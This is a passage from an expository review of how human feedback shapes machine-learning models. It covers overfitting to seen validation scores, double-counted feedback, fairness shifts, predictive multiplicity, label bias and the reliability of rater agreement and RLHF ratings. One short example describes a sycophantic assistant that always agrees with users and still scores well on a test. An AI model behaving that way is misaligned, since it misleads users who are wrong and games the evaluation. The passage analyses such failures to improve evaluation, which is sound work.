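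The claim about generalisation has a separate weakness, because Geissler and colleagues measured final accuracy on validation data whose scores the participants had already seen. The model never trained on this data, but the participants saw its scores after each edit and could use them to plan the next one. The study included no test on data kept from the participants.

### When the visible score rises and the real one doesn't

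Wu, Weld and Heer kept those two kinds of data apart in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). They recruited 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each participant's model learned from 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features.

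Participants went through 56 words one at a time and decided whether the model should use each one. The screen showed examples of the word in context and the model's scores with and without it. These scores came from a development set of 100 reviews, which had the same role as HILL's validation data. The model retrained after every removal. Wu and colleagues compared the first and last models on 2,500 other reviews that participants got no feedback on.

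Wu and colleagues measured F1, which here combines the share of flagged reviews that deserve the flag with the share of all reviews deserving it that the model finds. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set, a drop small enough to be chance. Participants could see the development score, and if Wu and colleagues had reported only that score, they would have found a four-point gain from human guidance.

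Small samples easily produce such false gains. In a set of 100 reviews, two changed predictions can move accuracy by two points. Removing a harmless word will sometimes raise accuracy by chance, and a person who keeps only the changes that raise accuracy will collect improvements that don't carry over to new reviews.

Participants said they relied much more on their sense of whether a word was positive or negative than on the score, rating the importance of the two at 4.2 and 2.0 out of 5. Wu and colleagues' averages imply that participants' choices agreed with the score on only about 30 of the 56 words. Following the score slightly more often than not may have been enough, particularly if people did so when the difference was large.

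Editing could have no benefit on average and still help under some conditions, so Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions. They varied the dataset, the amount of data, the learning algorithm, the editing strategy and whether the simulated user trusted the score, the sentiment of the words or a mixture of the two. None of the three kinds of user or the three editing strategies improved the test score overall.

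Editing helped slightly with 500 examples for training and development combined, had no clear effect with 1,000 and did harm with 5,000. A person's general knowledge of English can fill gaps when examples are scarce, but with more examples, the data provide better evidence about each word than the person has. Editing also helped models under extremely strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, but those models still performed poorly.

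### Counting the same data twice

If a person's answer partly reflects the model's own estimate, a model that treats the answer as independent evidence counts its original data twice.

Suppose ten observations of some quantity average 2. The user's own experience is worth another ten observations and points to 0. The system shows the user its average of 2, and the user sensibly combines the two sources and reports

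(10 × 2 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 1.

This is already the right answer, because it uses all the evidence once. But suppose the system takes the report as 20 fresh observations and adds them to its original ten. It gets

(10 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 30 = 1.33.

The original data now count twice, which has pulled the estimate back towards 2. The system also counts 30 observations when the evidence is worth only 20.

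More rounds make the second problem worse. Suppose the user sees 1.33, accepts that it rests on 30 observations, adds the same ten at 0 and reports 1 again. The system's estimate moves to 1.14 after the second round and 1.07 after a third. The estimate is approaching the right answer, but by then the system treats 20 observations as 150, so new data that contradicted the estimate would hardly move it.

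The remedy is to work out what the user knew before seeing the system's estimate. The user's report of 1 represents 20 observations with a total of 20. Ten of these are the system's own, and they also total 20. Subtracting them leaves the user's own ten observations, which total 0.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to probabilities. The model predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from 824 words and phrases in customer reviews, and was trained on only 500 reviews. Participants moved a slider to say how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's estimate for 22 others.

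Bayes' theorem says that a rational person's odds after seeing the model's estimate equal the odds the model showed multiplied by the strength of the person's own evidence. (Odds are the probability that a word is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't.) Dividing therefore recovers the person's own contribution:

strength of own evidence = odds the person reported / odds the model showed.

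For the keyword "best", the model's average estimate was 0.89, and participants who saw that estimate answered 0.90 on average. These correspond to odds of 8.1 and 9, a ratio of only 1.1, so the participants added almost no evidence. A system that treated their 0.90 as independent evidence would multiply 8.1 by 9 and calculate a 98.6% probability that the word mattered. With the correction, the probability is 90%.

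The model's estimate for "good" was only 0.26, but participants answered 0.71, so their own evidence must have favored "good" by about 7 to 1. Their answer already took the model's low estimate into account. Without the correction, the system would count that estimate a second time and arrive at 0.46.

Daee and colleagues measured the mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars, on 4,649 other reviews. The error was 1.835 without human input, 1.744 with answers from people who had seen the estimates, and 1.705 with those answers corrected. Human knowledge therefore helped even when the system counted its data twice, but the double counting reduced the possible improvement by about 30%. The correction lowered the error for each of the 22 participants.

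The correction assumes that people combine evidence perfectly, which is doubtful. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't considered the model's estimates much, and if so, there was less influence to remove. The correction reduced the correlation between the participants' answers and the model's estimates from 0.46 to −0.017, which Daee and colleagues take as a sign of success. But the answers of people whose sliders started at zero also correlated with the model's estimates, at 0.33, presumably because both the people and the model had learned something true about the words. A perfect correction should preserve that kind of agreement, so this one may remove too much.

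### Why the studies reach different results

The three studies differ in what people could change and in how firmly the change bound the model.

| Study | What people changed | Effect of an edit on the model | Data for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues | Layout of examples and classes | One part of the loss | Validation data whose scores people saw |
| Wu and colleagues | Which words the model could use | Absolute | Separate test data |
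| Daee and colleagues | Probability that a word is relevant | Evidence the model weighs | Separate test data |

The last column explains part of the disagreement. Geissler and colleagues' gains are comparable with the development scores in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and those scores also rose. Daee and colleagues warn that a validation set becomes another training set once users react to its results.

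But this probably doesn't account for all of HILL's gain. Wu and colleagues' participants made 56 decisions with feedback from only 100 reviews. HILL's participants had four rounds of edits, and most of the gain followed the first round, when they had not yet seen how the model responded to any edit, so they had much less opportunity to collect lucky improvements. A final test on new data might well confirm a gain, though perhaps a smaller one than in the best run. Jordan found that CIFAR-10 networks that did unusually well on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half, at least after long training.

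How strictly each system enforced the edits probably mattered too. When a participant in Wu and colleagues' study removed a useful word, the model lost it completely. In HILL, the classification loss could counteract a bad edit, and in Daee and colleagues' system the reviews could outweigh a mistaken opinion. Wu and colleagues suggest treating users' decisions as uncertain evidence instead of as commands.

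Their participants could also contribute less. A statistical ranking had already selected the 56 words as the most informative, and participants could only remove some of them. Daee and colleagues' participants could mark a word such as "good" as relevant even when the model had rated its relevance as doubtful. This fits the simulations, in which human knowledge helped most when the model had little data.

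An operator can detect false gains with a separate test set, as Wu and colleagues did. They also suggest a reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals about the data, so an operator can use the same set many times without fitting the model to it.

### Looking for a leaning in a steered model

The other half of Geissler and colleagues' conclusion, about bias, rests on what participants said. They explained their edits using their own ideas of how the classes relate, such as that animals belong together. This shows that personal ideas entered the training, but not that they changed which mistakes the finished models made. For example, nobody took the model of a participant who had grouped the animals and compared how often it confused cats with dogs and how often it confused cats with trucks.

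The questionnaire included the statement "The system biased me", and average agreement was 23 out of 100. The statement is about the tool's influence on the person, rather than the person's influence on the model. Self-reports are weak evidence even of the tool's influence, since few of the analysts in the Anthropic trial mentioned the agent that had swayed their choices.

Geissler and colleagues also argue that HILL is less prone to overfitting from human bias because edits affect the model only through the loss, and they cite the accuracy results in support. But overall accuracy can rise even as a model becomes more biased, so bias needs to be tested separately.

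Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, ran such a test with a model that decides on loan applications. In their second study, 66 people, mostly without expertise in AI, could mark a decision as unfair and change how much weight the model gave to each of an applicant's attributes. The system reversed the marked decisions, added them to the training data and immediately retrained that participant's copy of the model. Participants could watch its accuracy and two measures of fairness change, and undo their last edit.

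One measure was the parity ratio, the acceptance rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Taka and colleagues later also trained models on everyone's combined feedback.

| | Before feedback | Unfair decisions reversed | Reversed decisions and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Parity ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
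| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In the last column, accuracy is down by less than two points. An operator might accept that drop or dismiss it as noise, since the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.4 points with 1,000 test applications. But an operator who looked only at accuracy would miss that the least favoured age group went from 68 acceptances for every 100 in the most favoured group to 53.

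The direction of the effect varied across studies. In Taka and colleagues' first study, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its consequences, and the pooled models became fairer on the same measure, by about 2% on average. But about a quarter of participants made their own model less equal between men and women, and participants' age, gender and ethnicity didn't predict the effect of their feedback. An earlier experiment, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), also found that changes to the weights made a model fairer across all users, although some people's input made it less fair.

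Pooling the feedback may have created some of the age gap. On the second fairness measure, which compares how often the model correctly and wrongly approves people in each group, participants' individual models became about 5 to 7% fairer between age groups on average, while the pooled models became 13 to 24% less fair. Taka and colleagues note that everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same few cases. The pooled training data therefore repeated those cases, sometimes with contradictory labels.

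The participants may not have intended to change how the model treated age. On average they barely changed the weight on age, but those who adjusted the weight on owning property more than doubled it. If younger applicants are less likely to own property, that edit could lower their acceptance rate, even though the participants who made it were trying to make the decisions fairer.

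## Why a model can generalise well and still carry its teacher's bias

The loan models in Taka and colleagues' study lost less than two points of accuracy while the gap between age groups widened considerably. Accuracy may not reveal such a change because it counts correct answers regardless of who receives them or who decided what was correct. It can also rise when a model adopts its teachers' leanings, because some leanings improve predictions.

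### A leaning can reduce error

The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose a news site uses a handful of ratings to estimate how hostile each discussion is, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The estimates are right on average but scatter widely, with a variance of 4, so their expected squared error is also 4.

An editor believes that most discussions are close to neutral and has the operator halve every estimate. This cuts the variance of each estimate from 4 to 1. If a discussion's true value is 2, the halved estimate averages 1, so its bias is −1. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 1 + 1 = 2. The original estimate was unbiased, but its expected squared error was 4.

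For a very hostile discussion with a true value of 6, the halved estimate averages 3, and the error rises from 4 to 9 + 1 = 10. If nine in ten discussions have a true value of 2 and the rest 6, the average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 4 for the unbiased estimates. The editor's rule would therefore have a lower average error than the unbiased estimates on new discussions of the same mix, but it would badly understate the hostility of the worst ones.

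The advantage depends on having little data. With four times as many ratings, the variance of the original estimate falls to 1. If the true value is 2, halving the estimate then gives an error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse than the error of 1 from leaving it alone. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' simulations, human edits helped most when data were scarce.

Every learner also needs an inductive bias, a preference among the rules that fit its data. Suppose a filter's only inputs are whether a comment contains an insult, whether it contains swearing and whether it addresses another reader. These three yes-or-no inputs allow eight kinds of comment and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into toxic and harmless. If raters have labelled five kinds, eight rules still fit every label. For each unlabelled kind, four of those rules give "toxic" and four give "harmless".

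Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) called any basis for choosing among such rules a "bias", as Gordon and Desjardins note. A teacher's assumption can be that basis. If an operator's edits favour rules that treat swearing alone as harmless, the filter may do well on a site where friends swear at each other, but it will repeatedly make the same mistake on a site where people swear to hurt.

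### Many models score equally well

Suppose an operator tests a comment filter on 1,000 comments, 900 by members of group A and 100 by members of group B. The filter gets 10% of each group's comments wrong, or 100 in all. After a round of feedback, it gets 9% of group A's comments and 20% of group B's wrong, for a total of 81 + 20 = 101 errors. Errors for group B have doubled, but overall accuracy has fallen only from 90.0% to 89.9%. The standard error of an accuracy figure from 1,000 comments is almost a full percentage point, so the drop would look like noise to the operator.

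Feedback can only bias a model without making it less accurate if there are models with similar accuracy that make different mistakes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The 50 cases with exactly one of the features are positive, and the 50 with both or neither are negative. A linear rule, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four such rules are each correct on 75 cases and wrong on a different 25. Accuracy gives no reason to choose one of these rules over another, so a teacher's preference could decide which 25 cases the model gets wrong without changing its score.

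Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity and measure it in two ways. Both compare a baseline model with competing models whose error rates are within a chosen tolerance of the baseline's. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

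Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong about it. If the baseline's error rate is R and the other's is at most R + ε, where ε is the tolerance, discrepancy can't exceed 2R + ε. For example, a comment filter that is 90% accurate and one that is 89% accurate could disagree on as many as 21% of comments.

Marx and colleagues measured how much models with similar accuracy can disagree on real data. One of their datasets covers 5,380 US defendants and records whether each was arrested again. The best linear model was wrong on 33.4% of test cases. A competing model was wrong on 34.5%, but its predictions differed from the best model's on 15.1% of test cases. On the training data, competing models with error rates within one percentage point of the best model's together contradicted its predictions for 44% of people.

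This can also affect some groups more than others. In a related dataset on violent crime, predictions depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. An ordinary search can miss most of this ambiguity. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models with different settings to the first dataset, they found an ambiguity of only 10%.

Training a modern neural network can also produce many different models with equally good held-out performance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a training procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The versions differed only in their random seeds, which set the random numbers used in training. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the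 standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues then used sentences in which a pronoun could refer either to someone named by profession or to another person. Each sentence had enough clues to find the right answer without relying on gender. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed a model's answer for each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that job in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. Standard accuracy barely predicted which models relied more on the stereotype.

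Later work extends the finding to decisions about individuals. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models' predictions for some patients depend on a random seed. It adds that disagreement between models may reveal a bias or error that a single model would hide. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes a measure for auditing one decision at a time. The measure compares a reference model's answer for a case with competing models' answers for slightly altered copies of that case.

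D'Amour and colleagues' experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can change without reducing its accuracy. Random seeds produced that variation, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback would have the same effect. But the HILL participants' varied edits may also have made their models behave differently in ways that accuracy didn't measure.

A bias shared by the raters pushes every training run in the same direction, unlike the random seed, whose effect varies between runs. An operator could therefore retrain the filter ten times with different seeds and find that all ten versions agree, even though all of them are biased.

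This limits what an operator can achieve by making competing models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reconcile the models in a Rashomon set, which is a group of models with similar accuracy. The first corrects outliers, cases whose labels none of the good models can predict. The second uses validation data to find and fix models that are biased in the region around a case. The third finds pairs of models that disagree in such a region and adjusts their predictions. If the same raters labelled the training and validation data, a fix based on those labels could make the models agree with the raters' shared bias.

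### When the test labels share the bias

A test can also reward a bias directly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test comments are in African American English, and all 100 are harmless by the reference standard. The raters wrongly label 30 of them toxic and get everything else right. One filter has learned this bias and reproduces the raters' labels on all 100, while a filter without the bias correctly passes them all. Both filters make the same 50 mistakes on the other 900 comments.

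| | Accuracy by the raters' labels | Accuracy by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the raters' habit | 95% | 92% |
| Filter without it | 92% | 95% |

An operator who has only the raters' labels will choose the first filter and conclude that removing the habit lowers accuracy by three points. Random mistakes do much less damage because a filter can't learn to predict them. If the raters had mislabelled 3% of comments at random, the better filter would still score higher, at about 92.3% compared with about 89.5% for the worse one.

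In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) observed such a reversal in real data. They used a dataset of 856 students' actual school results and other people's predictions of those results. They trained models on the predictions, using several methods intended to make a model treat groups more equally. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when they tested the models against more of the human predictions, but with higher accuracy when they tested the same models against the actual results. The methods with the best balance of fairness and accuracy on the human predictions did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and school results may contain biases of their own, but here the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy came from the labels.

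In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that there are always ideal distributions of data on which the same classifier achieves both the best fairness and the best accuracy, even if it seems to sacrifice accuracy on the data at hand. The proof doesn't establish that the real world matches any of those distributions, so an operator still needs evidence about which labels are wrong. Fairness scores aren't a safe substitute for accuracy either, because, as *How to be fair?* (2024) points out, biased data distort both measurements.

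An early OpenAI experiment with text shows how good a model can look when the raters who trained it also judge it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a model learned to summarise Reddit posts from comparisons made by raters from the company Scale AI. The model learned largely to copy from the posts, and in the final test Scale's raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

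When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with Scale's raters only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. They call it "perilous" to test a model with the same people who gave the training feedback, because the test can show that the model fits those people's judgments but not that the judgments capture what matters.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, estimated the size of this advantage by simulating two companies that each sell training data and also rank the resulting models. GPT-4o stood in for one company's raters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other's. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both judges then compared the two models' replies to 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers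 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time, so the top-ranked model depended on the judge. The effect could be larger or smaller with human raters, who vary more from one another than repeated calls to one AI model do.

Checking where a model disagrees with its labels won't reliably expose bias it learned from them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested such an audit on models that outline regions in images. The audit underestimated severe bias when the model had learned the faulty outlines, because its predictions then matched the labels.

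### Tests on people absent from training

If a model has learned the habits of particular people, it should do worse on material from others. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three language datasets for which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences. They trained BERT without the examples from five of the less prolific writers, then tested it on those examples. For comparison, they repeated the process with a random test set of the same size. They did this for five groups of writers in each dataset.

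| Dataset | Writers | Change in accuracy with unseen writers, by group | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −16.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −1.1 |
| MNLI | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 points | −0.8 |

The OpenBookQA test sets had only roughly 45 to 130 questions, but accuracy fell by more than 12 points for all five groups. Accuracy did not fall consistently on the other two datasets.

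A model might score low on unseen writers only because those writers wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues checked this with the five most prolific writers in each dataset. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a writer's examples from the test set into training and removed other examples to keep the training set the same size. If the questions were just hard, adding a few more of them to training shouldn't help much. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, so the model had evidently needed to see how each person wrote. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the differences between writers there were probably due to difficulty.

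BERT is small by current standards, and Parmar and colleagues found that larger models depended less on crowdworkers' habitual wording. The subjects in Geva and colleagues' study also wrote the examples, and a person's writing contains far more patterns a model can recognise than a choice between two answers does.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports a much smaller effect for raters who only compare answers. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' comparisons and tested them on the fifth. According to the paper's appendix, the models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by unseen raters and 69.6% of choices by raters in the training groups. The two figures are probably swapped, but the gap is under three points either way.

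This is good evidence that the reward models hadn't memorised individual raters' quirks, but not that they were free of a bias all the raters shared. The unseen raters came from the same pool, so a reward model that had learned such a bias would still predict their choices well.

Individual raters have habits that a model can learn. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave language models a separate set of adjustable numbers for each rater. This raised one model's accuracy in predicting a particular person's label from 63% to 70% on a dataset in which 82 people labelled emotions in text. The same people labelled the training and test data, as in a recent competition on modelling disagreement between raters. The competition's report, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), lists performance on unseen raters as an open issue.

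### When the population or the use changes

A bias can have little effect on a model's test error rate because the people it harms are rare in the test data. The filter that errs on 9% of group A's comments and 20% of group B's has an overall error rate of (9 + 11s)%, where s is group B's share of all comments. In the test, group B's share was 10% and the error rate was 10.1%. If the site becomes popular with group B and the group's share rises to 50%, the error rate rises to 14.5%, although the filter hasn't changed. When group B's share is below about 9%, the biased filter makes fewer errors overall than one that errs on 10% of each group's comments.

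The same can happen with sycophancy. If the users in a test are right 95% of the time, an assistant that always agrees with them scores 95% and looks slightly better than one that checks each claim and is right 93% of the time. Among users who are right only 60% of the time, the assistant that always agrees scores 60%, while the one that checks still scores 93%.

Sometimes a teacher's judgment is visible in the input. D'Amour and colleagues describe a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis in any test on similar photographs. The ink won't be there when someone photographs a mole before seeing a doctor.

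D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease, again with different random seeds. The versions performed similarly on photographs from the camera types used in training, but their performance varied more on a camera type absent from training. Two versions gave almost equally reliable risk estimates on the familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

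Two models that lead to the same decisions in one use can lead to different decisions in another, even if the population stays the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. An agency that acts only on risks above 50% would not act on that person's case under either model, but if it later lowered the threshold to 30%, it would act under the second model only.

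This problem arises whenever a company uses a reward model on new kinds of requests. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of comparisons and tested them on others covering the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Their immediate teacher was a smaller reward model, so the study concerns human bias only indirectly.

Le and colleagues trained one reward model on the HelpSteer3 collection, using a method designed to help it transfer. The model beat its teacher by 0.33 points on held-out comparisons from that collection. It was 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but 4.69 points better on a third collection. The held-out score did not indicate whether the model would do better or worse than its teacher on the other two collections.

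### Evidence that generalisation survived

To show that feedback preserved accuracy, an operator needs to rule out a drop larger than some stated margin, and a small test can't do this. Suppose that on 5% of comments, one of the two filters, old or new, is right and the other is wrong. With n test comments, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is then the square root of 0.05/n, or about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 comments. Even if the two filters score the same on those comments, a true loss of 1.4 points is still plausible. If they scored the same on 4,000 comments, the operator could rule out a loss of one point. The test comments must also have played no part in earlier edits or settings.

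The labels should come from people outside the training pool who judge the comments without seeing the filter's output. The instructions also need an independent check, because new people who read the old ones may repeat the old mistakes. If the reference standard is the opinion of the site's users, the raters should be a sample of those users, but if it is a matter of fact, someone has to verify the facts.

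The same raters should also judge both versions of the model, with each rater doing the same share of the ratings. *HERO* (2026) warns that a change in the mix of raters between two rounds of testing can look like a change in the model. Suppose a strict rater approves 60% of answers and a lenient one 80%. If the strict rater's share of the ratings falls from half to a fifth, the approval rate rises from 70% to 76% even though the answers are no better.

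Each group needs enough cases for its results to be informative. With 100 comments from group B and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is three points. Reducing it to one point takes 900 comments. The operator can collect extra comments from the group and give them less weight when calculating overall accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers by skin type. For one type, with 798 test images, the models' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain. Another type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable conclusion.

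The operator should also test the model on a population that differs from the training data in ways the model is likely to encounter, such as comments from another site or users who are more often mistaken. Held-out comparisons are only part of the evidence about a reward model's quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly want to judge reward models by the assistants they help produce.

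D'Amour and colleagues also recommend contrastive tests, in which a tester changes a single detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For the comment about fear for gay family members, the tester could replace "gay" with "elderly" and compare the two toxicity scores. The test requires no toxicity labels, so the raters' bias can't affect the result, though someone still has to decide that the two comments deserve the same score.

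## Auditing the feedback before it is used

An operator can test a filter by changing one word in a comment and comparing the scores. Similar tests on the people who label its training data can reveal some faults before any model learns from them. Labelling projects often rely on a simpler check, measuring how much their raters agree.

### Why raters who share a bias agree well

Raw agreement can mislead because people sometimes agree by luck. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Of all their labels, 35% are "statement" and 65% are "request", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. The pair's agreement is 15.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 45.5, which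 gives a chance-corrected score of 0.34.

Krippendorff's α is based on the same idea but uses disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0 and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. The statistic is popular partly because, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, it can handle missing labels and more than two raters.

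None of this uses the correct labels. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 40 are toxic by the reference standard. Two raters who learned the job together label everything correctly except 20 harmless comments in African American English, which both call toxic. Two other raters share no habits. Each mislabels four toxic comments and six harmless ones, and they never mislabel the same comment.

| | Raters with a shared habit | Raters with separate mistakes |
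|---|---|---|
| Comments on which they agree | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Krippendorff's α | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 90% |

Many projects treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable score. A project that did so would keep the first pair and reject the second, although the second pair is more accurate. The second pair's mistakes are also easier to fix, because a third rater could settle the 20 split votes. The first pair's mistakes are harder to notice because they produce no split votes. Raters can also agree because they have all misread the guidelines in the same way, as *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out.

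A low α doesn't prove that labels are bad, either. When one label is rare, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements can lower α a lot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of labels, each less than 14% positive, in which raters agreed more than 85% of the time but α was below 0.45. Measured agreement also depends on the statistic. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered yes to one question 11.8% of the time. Their agreement was 0.411 on Fleiss' κ, a relative of α, but 0.846 on Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is.

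Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. Finding these patterns requires more information about each rater than a single overall score provides.

### Repeating and rewording items

A rater who is shown the same item twice may rate it differently each time. In the earlier sum, rating = q + b + c + e, the quality q, the rater's leaning b and the shared shift c are the same both times, so any difference between the two ratings comes from the noise e.

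In *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on six decades of survey research, beginning with Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. Each example below, from the PRISM dataset, shows the scores one person gave the same chatbot answer on different occasions.

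| Type of response | What the rater does | Example | Suggested remedy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
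| Measurement artefact | Misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | An answer that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a user's political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training | 1 |

The last column covers 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical prompt and answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent ratings, the column can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. They also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which made them likely to classify inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They did so in all 18 such cases.

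To estimate how common inconsistency is, they looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, again using a 15-point threshold. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (35.7%) were inconsistent in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

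The PRISM figures are not very reliable. An appendix to the paper gives an overall rate of 54.9%, based on 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical answers. Nearly all the others had different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have had good reason to score differently.

PluriHarms provides a cleaner test of how wording affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of prompts and judged that three made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the ratings of these three pairs, the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but 7.9% of the time the rater scored the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points.

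Such inconsistency matters most when it shifts the average score. About 22% of raters gave very different scores to two versions of a question about security research, but the differences cancelled out, leaving nearly equal averages of 48.2 and 49.3. A similar share, 24%, gave very different scores to the two reactor prompts, but there the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters wouldn't remove that 15-point gap, because the wording pushed people in the same direction. The two reactor prompts may not have been perfectly equivalent, though. One researcher made all the judgments of equivalence, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent validation would help.

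### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were more permissive. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores.

Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than raters with above-median ratios did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

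However, this ratio doesn't use repeated items, and the prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm has a ratio of 0. A rater who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods has a higher ratio, despite paying closer attention. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect whether raters judge prompts by their topic or their details.

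Ghafouri and colleagues also used this ratio to filter raters in simulated panels of five, where a majority decided whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix counts the reversals differently, with 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some borderline verdicts would change with any selection of raters, and the paper does not compare these results with those from randomly chosen halves. It also does not show whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

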